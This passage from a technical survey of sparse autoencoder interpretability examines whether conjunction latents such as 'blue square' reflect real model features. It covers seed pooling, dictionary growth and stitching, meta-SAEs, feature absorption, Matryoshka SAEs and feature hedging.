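when each name stands for the sum of its component directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the general rule. A code with $m$ active latents is sure to be unique if the smallest set of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary has more than $2m$ members. For the grid that smallest set has four members, so the code is unique for one object but not for two. The encoder would give all four latents the same score, and "blue circle" could fire on a text that contains only a blue square and a red circle. If the model represented each combination separately, the two sides would differ and the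 SAE could tell them apart.

### Pooling latents from several seeds

If the differences between seeds are arbitrary, one can try to average them out by combining runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this by building an SAE from the most reproducible latents of many runs. Compared with an ordinary SAE, it did slightly better on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and on finding known concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), but slightly worse on two tests of targeted intervention. Brief training after assembly lowered the reappearance probabilities of some latents, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help reconstruction.

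The method is particularly weak on conjunctions. It goes through the runs in order and adds a latent to the pool only if its cosine with every latent already there is below 0.7. A "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". Suppose the first run learned the full grid of color-shape conjunctions and every later run learned the components. All the conjunctions would enter the pool, since their cosines with one another are at most 0.5, and the components would then be rejected as duplicates. Each conjunction would also get a reappearance probability of 1, because its components would match it in every later run. An artifact from a single run could therefore displace the latents that recurred. If the components had a slightly negative cosine with each other, their cosines with the conjunction would fall just below 0.7, and the pool would keep both the conjunctions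 and the components.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the latents instead. In their simplest method, they train eight SAEs from different seeds, join the dictionaries and average the reconstructions. On Pythia-160M, latents in one such ensemble had an average best cosine similarity of 0.73 with latents in others, compared with 0.20 for single SAEs with as many latents in total. But the ensembles are redundant. When they tried to remove gender information from a profession classifier by deleting 20 latents, the ensemble did worse than the single large SAE, probably because there were more than 20 near-copies to delete. A recurring "blue square" artifact would likewise appear up to eight times.

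Another method, boosting, trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. This avoids most copies and did better on the gender test. But if the first SAE learns a "blue square" latent and reconstructs blue squares well, it leaves little error for later SAEs to learn from, so their training does not favor replacing that latent with separate ones for "blue" and "square".

Artifacts can recur across SAEs, at least in artificial data. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of SAEs on data with 512 known features. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more it tended to resemble a true feature (correlation 0.625). But about 15 latents in a typical SAE closely matched a latent in the other SAE and resembled no true feature. These latents rarely fired, and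 restarting runs with many inactive latents early on removed most of them. A conjunction of two common properties would be harder to detect, because it would fire often.

Good benchmark scores for a pooled dictionary wouldn't show that its latents correspond to true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and causal editing. In artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

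Pooling across seeds can filter out a conjunction that depends on the starting weights, provided the matching rule distinguishes it from its components. It can't filter out a conjunction, such as "blue square", that the training text favours in every run. That would require pooling SAEs trained on texts that differ in how often blue things are square.

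## What happens to latents when the dictionary grows?

Changing the dictionary size can show whether a conjunction latent depends on the number of latents in the SAE, which changing the seed can't show because that number stays the same. When a dictionary grows, some of the new latents capture things that the smaller SAE reconstructed badly, while others let the larger SAE use fewer active latents to represent what the smaller one already captured. Both groups include conjunctions, and a conjunction that first appears in a large dictionary may vanish in a larger one.

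### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 is a code that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The middle one had three, which fire on letters in base64, on digits in base64, and on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The third latent's rule was not obvious at first, and the researchers worked it out from the latent's strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

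The narrower latents also differ in what they predict. The digit latent gives much lower scores to digits as the next token, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token.

"Digit in base64" is a conjunction, since digits are common outside base64 and base64 also contains letters. "Base64 that encodes text" is a subtype of base64, just as commas are a subtype of punctuation. Bricken and colleagues often saw conjunctions appear as the dictionary grew. A small dictionary had a latent for a token or for a kind of text, and a larger one had latents for the token in that kind of text. For example, the smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the scores of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest has a version for machine learning, which raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier".

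"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a small dictionary summarises this set with less specific features. On that view, the conjunctions that appear as a dictionary grows bring the dictionary closer to what the model represents.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues examined growth more directly by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents.

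They first match each latent in the larger of two SAEs to the latent in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is below 0.7, they call the larger SAE's latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE. If it is above 0.7, they call it a reconstruction latent. The smaller SAE already has a similar latent, so adding this one would put much the same direction into the reconstruction twice.

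They therefore swap reconstruction latents instead of adding them. They link every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine exceeds 0.7. The links form small connected groups, and they exchange each group as a whole, taking out the smaller SAE's members and putting in the larger SAE's. If $A$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set taken from the larger, the stitched SAE's output is

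$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{b}^{A} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{b}^{B} + \sum_{i\in A} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j\in B} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of latents that come from $A$. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it fires on the same tokens as before. The way of averaging the two offsets hardly matters, because they are nearly identical in all these SAEs.

Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, say they chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily. It lies near the point where adding a latent switches from lowering the smaller SAE's error to raising it. It is also close to 0.707, the cosine between an equal mixture and each of its two components.

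Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%, a little over half of the difference between the two SAEs' errors. Leask and colleagues concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete, because the smallest SAE had left some information out entirely.

The added latents also made the code less sparse. Bussmann and Leask built an SAE of 1,425 latents this way, and it had an L0 of 53, compared with less than 40 for the ordinary SAE of 1,536 latents. A weaker sparsity penalty would also have raised L0 and lowered the error, so such changes should be judged by error and L0 together, as a commenter on the post advised.

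One of the 657 novel latents fires on "make sure". If it fires only on the phrase, it is a conjunction, because both words often occur without the other. The most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's is only 0.293 higher. So a conjunction can add information that the smaller SAE lacked. This information may have been missing because the model represents "make sure" as something other than the sum of "make" and "sure", or because the smaller SAE, with only 768 latents, had no good latents for the two words.

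Swapping reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Most individual swaps raised the error, but when Leask and colleagues added all the novel latents first and then made the swaps, the error fell on average at both stages. Among the eight ordinary SAEs, those with 3,072 or more latents all have an L0 between 42 and 44, while their error falls from 1.89 to 1.14 as the dictionary grows. L0 may stay level because the two stages have opposite effects on it. New latents for missing information increase the number active on a token, and swaps to narrower or combined latents reduce it again.

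The 0.7 threshold did not carry over to another model. For two SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, the latents that lowered the error mostly had a cosine below 0.4. The threshold matters for conjunctions because an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular components has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, so the reconstruction group can include equal mixtures of two components at 0.7 and of up to six at 0.4.

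### Latents that resemble two smaller ones

Weekdays are an example of ordinary feature splitting. The smallest GPT-2 SAE has a latent for weekdays in general, and the SAE with 49,152 latents has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and the rest. The direction of the general weekday latent is close to the average of the directions of the separate day latents.

Leask and colleagues also found the reverse, where one latent in the larger SAE has high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller one. A "blue square" latent formed from "blue" and "square" would produce this pattern, while splitting alone would not. This pattern is the most direct sign in trained SAEs that conjunctions form as dictionaries grow. They published examples, but not a count of how many latents in the larger SAE match two or more in the smaller one.

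A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the threshold of 0.7 misses most conjunctions. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, a latent has a cosine above 0.7 with both only if it lies within about half a degree of their midpoint. A latent that gives "blue" twice the weight of "square" has cosines of 0.89 and 0.45, so it looks like an ordinary narrower version of "blue".

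The condition is easier to meet when the two smaller latents resemble each other. If their cosine is 0.2, the latent can lie anywhere within about 6 degrees of the midpoint. But two similar latents may be overlapping versions of the same thing, so a latent between them needn't be a conjunction. Leask and colleagues allow for this when they describe such latents as interpolations or compositions. To tell which a latent is, one has to check whether it fires only when both properties are present.

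### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

If latents in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It used an average of 4 active meta-latents for each direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

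The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its direction decomposes into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposes into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words that begin with R, and activities in general. Some decompositions are less convincing. For example, the latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for cities in California.

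To check that the parts made sense more generally, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong candidates were random latents, so one relevant part was often enough. For example, "sports" alone would usually distinguish rugby from four unrelated subjects. The test therefore shows that the parts are related to the latent, but not that together they capture its full meaning.

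The meta-latents also resemble the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from smaller SAEs and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly. They concluded that large dictionaries contain combinations of the latents in small ones.

In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask (2024) tracked how one latent split as the dictionary grew. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it had split into seven latents, most of which had that meta-latent and others as well. The latent for "talk" as a noun also had a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence also had one for imperatives. These look like conjunctions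 of a word with a grammatical role.

For this experiment, the researchers trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. They point out that a direction found in dictionaries of several sizes appears several times in the training data, which makes the meta-SAE more likely to give it its own meta-latent. Latents from small dictionaries will therefore tend to look simple and latents from large ones compound, partly because the researchers pooled the dictionaries. The original meta-SAE doesn't have this problem because it was trained on a single dictionary.

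### Does GPT-2 lack a unit for Einstein?

Leask and colleagues take the decompositions as evidence that SAE latents are not atomic, meaning they can be divided further. The decomposition doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-2 has no feature for Einstein, only features for science, fame, Germany and so on.

Suppose the model does have a direction $\mathbf{e}$ that stands for Einstein alone. Text about Einstein also brings in science, fame and Germany, so the activation contains those directions too:

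$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{Einstein}} = \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{science}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{famous}} + \mathbf{g}_{\text{German}} + \dots$$

The sparsest way to reconstruct this sum is with a single latent that points along all of it. A meta-SAE will then find the parts that Einstein shares with other people, because they recur in many decoder directions. It will tend to leave out $\mathbf{e}$, which occurs in very few. If the latent combines six shared parts and $\mathbf{e}$, all equally strong, then recovering the shared parts perfectly would account for six sevenths of its squared length and leave $\mathbf{e}$ as the remainder. The meta-SAE would find the same list of parts in a model without $\mathbf{e}$.

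The two cases differ only in the remainder, and the meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained on average. The remainder may be larger for Einstein, since the six meta-latents have strengths between 0.19 and 0.31 and would account for only about 37% of the direction's squared length if they were perpendicular. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask say that Einstein is more than the sum of these meta-latents, and that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may break down further.

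In the dictionary of nine coloured shapes, where each latent is exactly the sum of its parts, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, would explain 100% of the variance. By contrast, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The actual figure of 55% shows that the latents share a lot of structure, but it is well below what we would see if every latent were a sum of about four shared parts and the meta-SAE had learned those parts properly.

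In the SAE with 3,072 latents, the closest direction to the Einstein latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with it. This is below the stitching threshold of 0.7, so the Einstein latent counts as novel relative to that dictionary, with information the smaller SAE lacks. Its meta-latents still make it look like a combination of familiar parts, so a latent can evidently be both novel and composed.

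The Einstein latent isn't a conjunction of its listed parts. Paul Ehrlich was also a famous German scientist whose name begins with E, and a latent that fires only on references to Einstein has to distinguish the two. Being Einstein implies being German and a scientist, just as being a comma implies being punctuation, so the latent resembles a child feature with several parents. "Blue square" is different because anything blue and square is a blue square. The Einstein latent is therefore weak evidence about conjunctions like "blue square", although it has become the standard example.

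The parts that a meta-SAE finds also depend on its own settings. Like any SAE, it is trained to use few active units, so if "German" and "scientist" often occur together in decoder directions, it can merge them into one unit. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask note that a meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as the original dictionary has latents would learn the original latents again. Whether a direction counts as divisible therefore depends partly on the size of the meta-SAE's dictionary, and dependence on dictionary size is the problem that meta-SAEs were meant to resolve. They are still useful for comparisons at fixed settings, as when Bussmann and colleagues used them on Matryoshka SAEs.

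An intervention gives somewhat better evidence that the parts affect the model's predictions. When Bussmann, Pearce and Leask replaced the Tokyo latent in GPT-2's SAE with the Paris latent, the model's predictions for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all changed to those of Paris. They then used meta-latents to edit the Tokyo direction, removing three of its parts and adding one for features of Romance languages. The model's top predictions for language and currency became French and the euro, while those for country and continent remained Japan and Asia. So at least some parts of a city's direction have partly separate effects on later layers.

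The separation was limited, since trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents produced only four of the 15 possible combinations of changed attributes. In the edit just described, Japan's lead over France in log probability shrank from 5.8 to 1.0. One successful edit used a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" to move Tokyo to France, which the researchers found hard to explain. They did not test whether the edits damaged the model's other predictions. Even if the parts have separate effects, there could still be an additional unit for the city.

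One could also try to prevent divisible latents during training. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its decoder directions. On GPT-2 large, the correlation between latents' firing fell by 7.5% and the accuracy score for their descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9%. A stronger penalty made both the correlations and the error worse, because it also forced apart directions that are genuinely related. Levinson remarks that "Einstein" may still be a good use of a latent.

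The penalty doesn't clearly remove conjunctions either. Two latents replaced a single latent for the word "too", one for the sense "also" and one for the sense "excessively". The second fires mainly where the text describes regret or a bad outcome, so it is more specific than the original latent in both word sense and context.

### Broad latents develop gaps

As a dictionary gains specific latents, the remaining broad ones can also change. Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word. Then they looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

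In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word fires instead. The second latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

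To see whether the model relies on that contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell far more than when they removed any other latent. They then took the probe's direction out of the latent and repeated the test. Removing what was left had no significant effect, so the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent was responsible for the model's answer.

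They repeated the test across many SAEs. They counted a case as absorption when no latent for the letter fired, the probe was still correct, and one other latent aligned with the probe had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where the broad latent fires weakly or where several latents, rather than one, represent the letter in its place.

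Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let the parent and child features have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{p} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{p}$, while the child latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{c}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If both features occur on a share $q$ of inputs and the parent alone on a share $r$, the L1 penalty is

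$$q\,(2-\delta) + r$$

which is lowest at full absorption. (With decoder directions fixed at length 1, the saving is smaller but doesn't disappear.)

In this construction, the parent latent keeps exactly the same decoder direction but stops firing on some of its cases. Comparing decoder directions would therefore show a perfect match for "starts with S" between a small dictionary and a large one, even if the latent in the large one no longer fired on dozens of words that start with S.

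The effect is weaker for components that can occur separately, such as "blue" and "square", than for "short", which always begins with S. In one toy experiment, the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. We should therefore expect a "blue" latent to fire less strongly on blue squares once a "blue square" latent exists, and to stop firing on them if nearly all squares are blue.

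### The limit of a very wide dictionary

Bricken and colleagues expected splitting to end at a set of true features. Dorrell found that splitting can instead continue until every data point has its own latent, because the L1 penalty favours one latent per ray.

Splitting stops earlier if many activations lie on the same ray, or if the remaining errors are small. Once a dictionary has converged, an extra latent can lower the loss only if some activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. A higher penalty therefore stops splitting sooner.

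Dorrell's limit is consistent with the proof that SAEs need at least $K$ latents for $K$ freely varying features, because the limit concerns a fixed set of activations. Features that vary freely produce infinitely many rays, too many for any finite dictionary. The limit is also an idealisation, so it describes how growing the dictionary tends to push the latents, but doesn't predict what an SAE with 100,000 latents will contain.

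That pressure makes conjunctions a passing stage. Suppose each object has one of three colours, one of three shapes and one of three sizes, and the model adds three perpendicular directions at equal strength. Each of these dictionaries reconstructs all 27 objects exactly:

| Number of latents | What they represent | L0 | L1 penalty per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | each colour, shape and size | 3 | 3.00 |
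| 12 | nine colour-shape pairs, three sizes | 2 | 2.41 |
| 27 | every full combination | 1 | 1.73 |

Only the second dictionary has a "blue square" latent. In the dictionary with 27 latents, "small blue square", "medium blue square" and "large blue square" replace it. The model is the same for all three dictionaries and has no unit for any combination.

The dictionary with 12 latents could also have paired colour with size, or shape with size. If all combinations are equally common, the three versions have the same loss, so runs with different seeds can learn different pairs. With 27 latents, only one such dictionary is possible. Agreement between seeds can therefore be low at a medium width and high at a large one, even though no conjunction is a unit of the model at either width.

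### Appearing, persisting and splitting again

If a conjunction latent appears only above some dictionary width, that is poor evidence for or against the model representing the conjunction as a unit. The latent may be an artifact that forms only when the dictionary has spare latents, as in the table. But a conjunction is also rarer than its components, so a small dictionary may have no room for it even if the model does represent it as a unit.

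Persistence from one width to the next means more, provided the latent still fires on the same tokens. A match on decoder direction isn't enough, since "blue square" has a cosine of 0.82 with each of the three narrower latents that replace it. A genuine match shows that the larger SAE would have gained nothing by using its extra latents to replace this one. That would happen if the model had a unit for blue squares, but also if blue and square occurred together often and in steady proportions, and little else varied regularly with them.

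A later split also isn't evidence against the model having a unit. The base64 and "talk" latents both split, possibly because the model also represents something else about the same tokens. If a model had a unit for blue squares and separate directions for size, a wide SAE could still learn a latent for "large blue square".

Stitching suggests a more informative measurement for a single conjunction. Start with a smaller SAE that has good latents for "blue" and "square", and suppose the model's activation on a blue square is

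$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} + \eta\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the component directions, $\mathbf{u}$ is a further direction perpendicular to both that appears only for the pair, and $\eta$ is its strength. The two component latents leave a squared error of $\eta^2$. Now replace them, on blue squares only, with the larger SAE's "blue square" latent. If $\eta$ is zero, L0 falls by one and the error stays the same. If the model adds something for the pair, the error falls too.

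The cosine threshold happens to pick up part of this difference. The conjunction's cosine with each component is $1/\sqrt{2+\eta^2}$, which drops below 0.7 once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.2. Stitching would therefore class a pure sum as a reconstruction latent and a sum with enough of its own direction as novel. Unequal weights or overlapping components would make this classification less reliable, so the change in error on blue squares is the better measure. But $\mathbf{u}$ might represent another property that blue squares in the training text happen to share, such as being large, so the test needs blue squares that vary in other respects.

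## Do Matryoshka and other hierarchical designs remove conjunction latents?

Matryoshka SAEs contain fewer latents that look like combinations than ordinary SAEs do, but still contain many. The design nests several dictionaries inside one another, and each has to reconstruct the activation alone. Reconstruction loss therefore rises if a "blue square" latent keeps "blue" and "square" from firing, provided those two latents belong to a smaller dictionary than "blue square" does. This condition often isn't met in a real SAE.

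### The Matryoshka loss on coloured shapes

A researcher first chooses a list of sizes $M = \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n\}$, where $m_n$ is the size of the whole dictionary. Each level of the SAE consists of the first $m$ latents, for one of these sizes. Bussmann and colleagues train all the levels together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\big\|\mathbf{x} - (D_{1:m}\,\mathbf{z}_{1:m} + \mathbf{b})\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

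Here $D_{1:m}$ contains the first $m$ decoder directions and $\mathbf{z}_{1:m}$ contains the first $m$ entries of the code. The last term, a standard addition, revives latents that have stopped firing. In the language-model experiments, BatchTopK picks the active latents once for the whole dictionary, so all levels share one sparsity budget.

Suppose a Matryoshka SAE is trained on the nine coloured shapes, with an inner level of six latents for the colours and shapes and an outer level that adds nine more. An ordinary SAE with 15 latents would do best with the nine combinations, at an L0 of 1. If the Matryoshka SAE did the same, only "blue square" would fire on a blue square. The outer level would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the inner level would have no active latent and so a squared error of $\|\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\|^2 = 2$. If "blue" and "square" fired instead, both levels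 would have an error of zero. A "blue square" latent that fired as well could only make the outer level worse.

The result changes if the model adds a term for the pair, so that the activation is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\eta\mathbf{u}$, with $\mathbf{u}$ again perpendicular to both components. The two component latents then leave an error of $\eta^2$. An outer latent can remove this error by pointing along $\mathbf{u}$ and firing only on blue squares.

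A calculation by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, suggests how large $\eta$ has to be. They consider a parent direction and $k$ active children, each with its own part of size $\alpha$. Using one latent per child adds $\lambda k$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty for each active latent. Using the parent alone adds $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. If a Matryoshka SAE already has the parent in its innermost level, adding a latent for each child's own part lowers the loss only if $\alpha^2 > \lambda$. By the same reasoning, firing the outer "blue square" latent lowers the loss only if $\eta^2 > \lambda$. Zhang and colleagues present the Matryoshka result as a hypothesis, because it assumes that training puts the parent in the innermost level.

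Under these conditions, an outer conjunction latent is better evidence of something extra in the activation than a conjunction latent in an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE's "blue square" latent points along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\eta\mathbf{u}$ and the Matryoshka one along $\mathbf{u}$, so their cosine is $\eta/\sqrt{2+\eta^2}$, which is 0.58 when $\eta = 1$ and reaches 0.7 only when $\eta$ is about 1.39. A researcher who compares the two designs by decoder direction could therefore miss a conjunction latent that appears in both, but comparing when the latents fire would reveal it.

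### When the components are not in an inner level

The argument works only if the inner level has room for all six components. Bussmann and colleagues gave their main SAE for Gemma-2-2B levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The last step adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary. If "blue", "square" and "blue square" are all in that last group, "blue square" can fire in place of the other two without worsening the reconstruction at any inner level. Latents added in the same step face the same pressures as latents in an ordinary SAE.

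The inner places go to whichever latents reduce the error most. This favours common latents, which are not necessarily components. A phrase such as "no longer" may occur more often than many single properties, so a latent for it could take an inner place instead of a rare component.

The sparsity budget must also let both components fire. Suppose only one latent may fire per object, and ignore the constant offset. If the components are in the inner level, each level reconstructs only the colour or only the shape, and the total error is 2. If six of the combinations are in the inner level and the other three are outside it, the inner level fails on a third of the objects, the outer level reconstructs them all, and the total error averages 0.67. So when L0 is too low, Matryoshka training will itself put conjunctions in the inner level.

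### What Matryoshka SAEs learned

Bussmann and colleagues began with artificial data built from a tree of 20 features, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parent latents stopped firing whenever one of their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the parents and the children almost exactly, helped by training that adjusted the sparsity penalty to match the true average number of active features.

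They found the same difference in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and another that fired on all the female words, including both names.

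On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

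These are large improvements, but all three tests involve a parent and its subtypes. "Lily" is always a female name in these stories, and "short" always begins with S. None includes a pair like "blue" and "square", where each part occurs without the other.

The evidence about such pairs is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues measured the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar direction in the same dictionary, and found a much lower average for Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of two SAEs with 36,864 latents each, which explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as there were directions, so it could in principle memorise a quarter of them and explain 25% of the variance even if the directions shared nothing. Subtracting that 25% leaves a shared part of 30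 percentage points for BatchTopK and 17 for Matryoshka.

Some of that fall is unrelated to conjunctions, because keeping a general punctuation latent also makes the directions for commas and full stops less similar. Neither measure shows how many product conjunctions remain, because neither depends on when a latent fires.

Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage on a chess model, where researchers know many of the properties an SAE ought to find. They performed like the other designs below an L0 of about 150 and slightly worse above it. Reconstructing a board requires knowing which piece stands on which square, so this is a rare test where combinations are part of the right answer. Bussmann and colleagues note that this model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses a much larger share of its capacity than the same L0 would in Gemma.

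### A latent in every level has not recurred

The innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE is part of every other level, so latent 500 in the level of 2,048 is also latent 500 in the level of 65,536, with the same encoder weights and decoder direction. If that latent is an artifact of training, it is present at all five sizes. Finding a "blue square" latent at every level is therefore a single observation. The eight GPT-2 SAEs used for stitching, by contrast, were trained separately.

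A latent's level does carry some information. An innermost latent affects all five terms of the loss and an outermost latent only one, so the inner latents have to be widely useful, and Bussmann and colleagues found that they fire more often. But latents that fire more often tend to recur more regardless of level, so a comparison of how well inner and outer latents recur across seeds has to control for firing frequency.

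A latent's level in the hierarchy also depends partly on the sizes the researcher picked. With three levels instead of five, absorption rose and reconstruction improved, so the SAE became more like an ordinary one. With ten levels, absorption fell slightly, but reconstruction got worse and the latents' descriptions became less accurate.

A fair test of recurrence across sizes needs separately trained dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues trained five BatchTopK SAEs with the same sizes as the levels of a Matryoshka SAE, and used them to compare reconstruction and shared structure. Matching individual latents between those SAEs and the Matryoshka levels would show which latents do not depend on the nesting.

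### Narrow levels mix correlated features

An inner level is a small SAE. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and some of the features tend to occur together, the reconstruction error alone can make the SAE mix them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this feature hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025).

Suppose the inner level has a "blue" latent but no "square" latent. A share $p$ of blue things are square, and squares are otherwise rare. Whenever "blue" fires, the best guess about the missing shape is $p$ times the square direction, so the decoder direction with the lowest error is $\mathbf{a}+p\,\mathbf{b}$. The outer level has its own "square" latent and pulls the other way, because any "square" in the "blue" latent is an error on blue circles. If the "blue" latent contains an amount $s$ of the square direction, the two levels together have an average error on blue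 things of

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 + (1-p)s^2$$

The first two terms come from the inner level. The third comes from the outer level, where the "square" latent can add the missing part of "square" on blue squares but cannot subtract the excess on blue circles. The minimum is at $s = p/(2-p)$. If half of all blue things are square, the "blue" latent contains a third as much "square" as "blue". If there are five levels and only the outermost has a "square" latent, that ratio rises to 0.44.

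This latent resembles a conjunction only in its direction, as do the mixtures that form when L0 is too low, and it should recur across seeds.

An inner level with only one latent to cover both properties will more readily learn "blue or square" than "blue square". Let blue squares occur on a share $q$ of inputs, and let "blue" alone and "square" alone each occur on a share $r$. A latent that fires on either property can reconstruct half of a lone "blue" or a lone "square", which leaves a total error of $r$. A latent that fires only on blue squares leaves an error of $2r$. The first is therefore better unless the penalty for each active latent exceeds 0.5. Both latents have the same decoder direction.

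Giving the inner levels less weight should reduce hedging, since they pull "square" into the "blue" latent. Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each level by the number of latents it adds, though for a different reason. The language model then predicted text from the reconstructions about as well as it did with BatchTopK, but absorption got worse. The inner losses that expose "blue" to hedging also protect it from absorption.

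Zhang and colleagues looked for hedging in an SAE for Pythia-160M by comparing the encoder and decoder directions of its latents. The median cosine was 0.94, and they concluded that hedging did not explain their results. That seems too quick, because a latent that hedges can also have a cosine this high. If the "blue" latent's encoder points along $\mathbf{a}$ and its decoder along $\mathbf{a}+\tfrac13\mathbf{b}$, the cosine between them is 0.95.

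### Penalising similar latents

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also discourages combinations, but without nesting. It adds a penalty that depends on how latents fire across a whole batch of tokens. An L1 penalty is the same whether one latent fires on all $N$ blue tokens or three latents each fire on a third of them. *C2R* instead squares each latent's activations, sums the squares over the batch and takes the square root. The penalty is then $\sqrt N$ for one latent and $3\sqrt{N/3}$ for three, which is 73% more.

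On $N$ coloured shapes, six component latents would have a total penalty of $6\sqrt{N/3}\approx 3.46\sqrt N$, while nine combination latents, each firing at $\sqrt2$, would have a total of $9\sqrt{2N/9}\approx 4.24\sqrt N$. Under L1, the combination latents have the lower penalty. But the method applies its penalty only to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and multiplies it by the square of their cosine, so perpendicular latents have no penalty.

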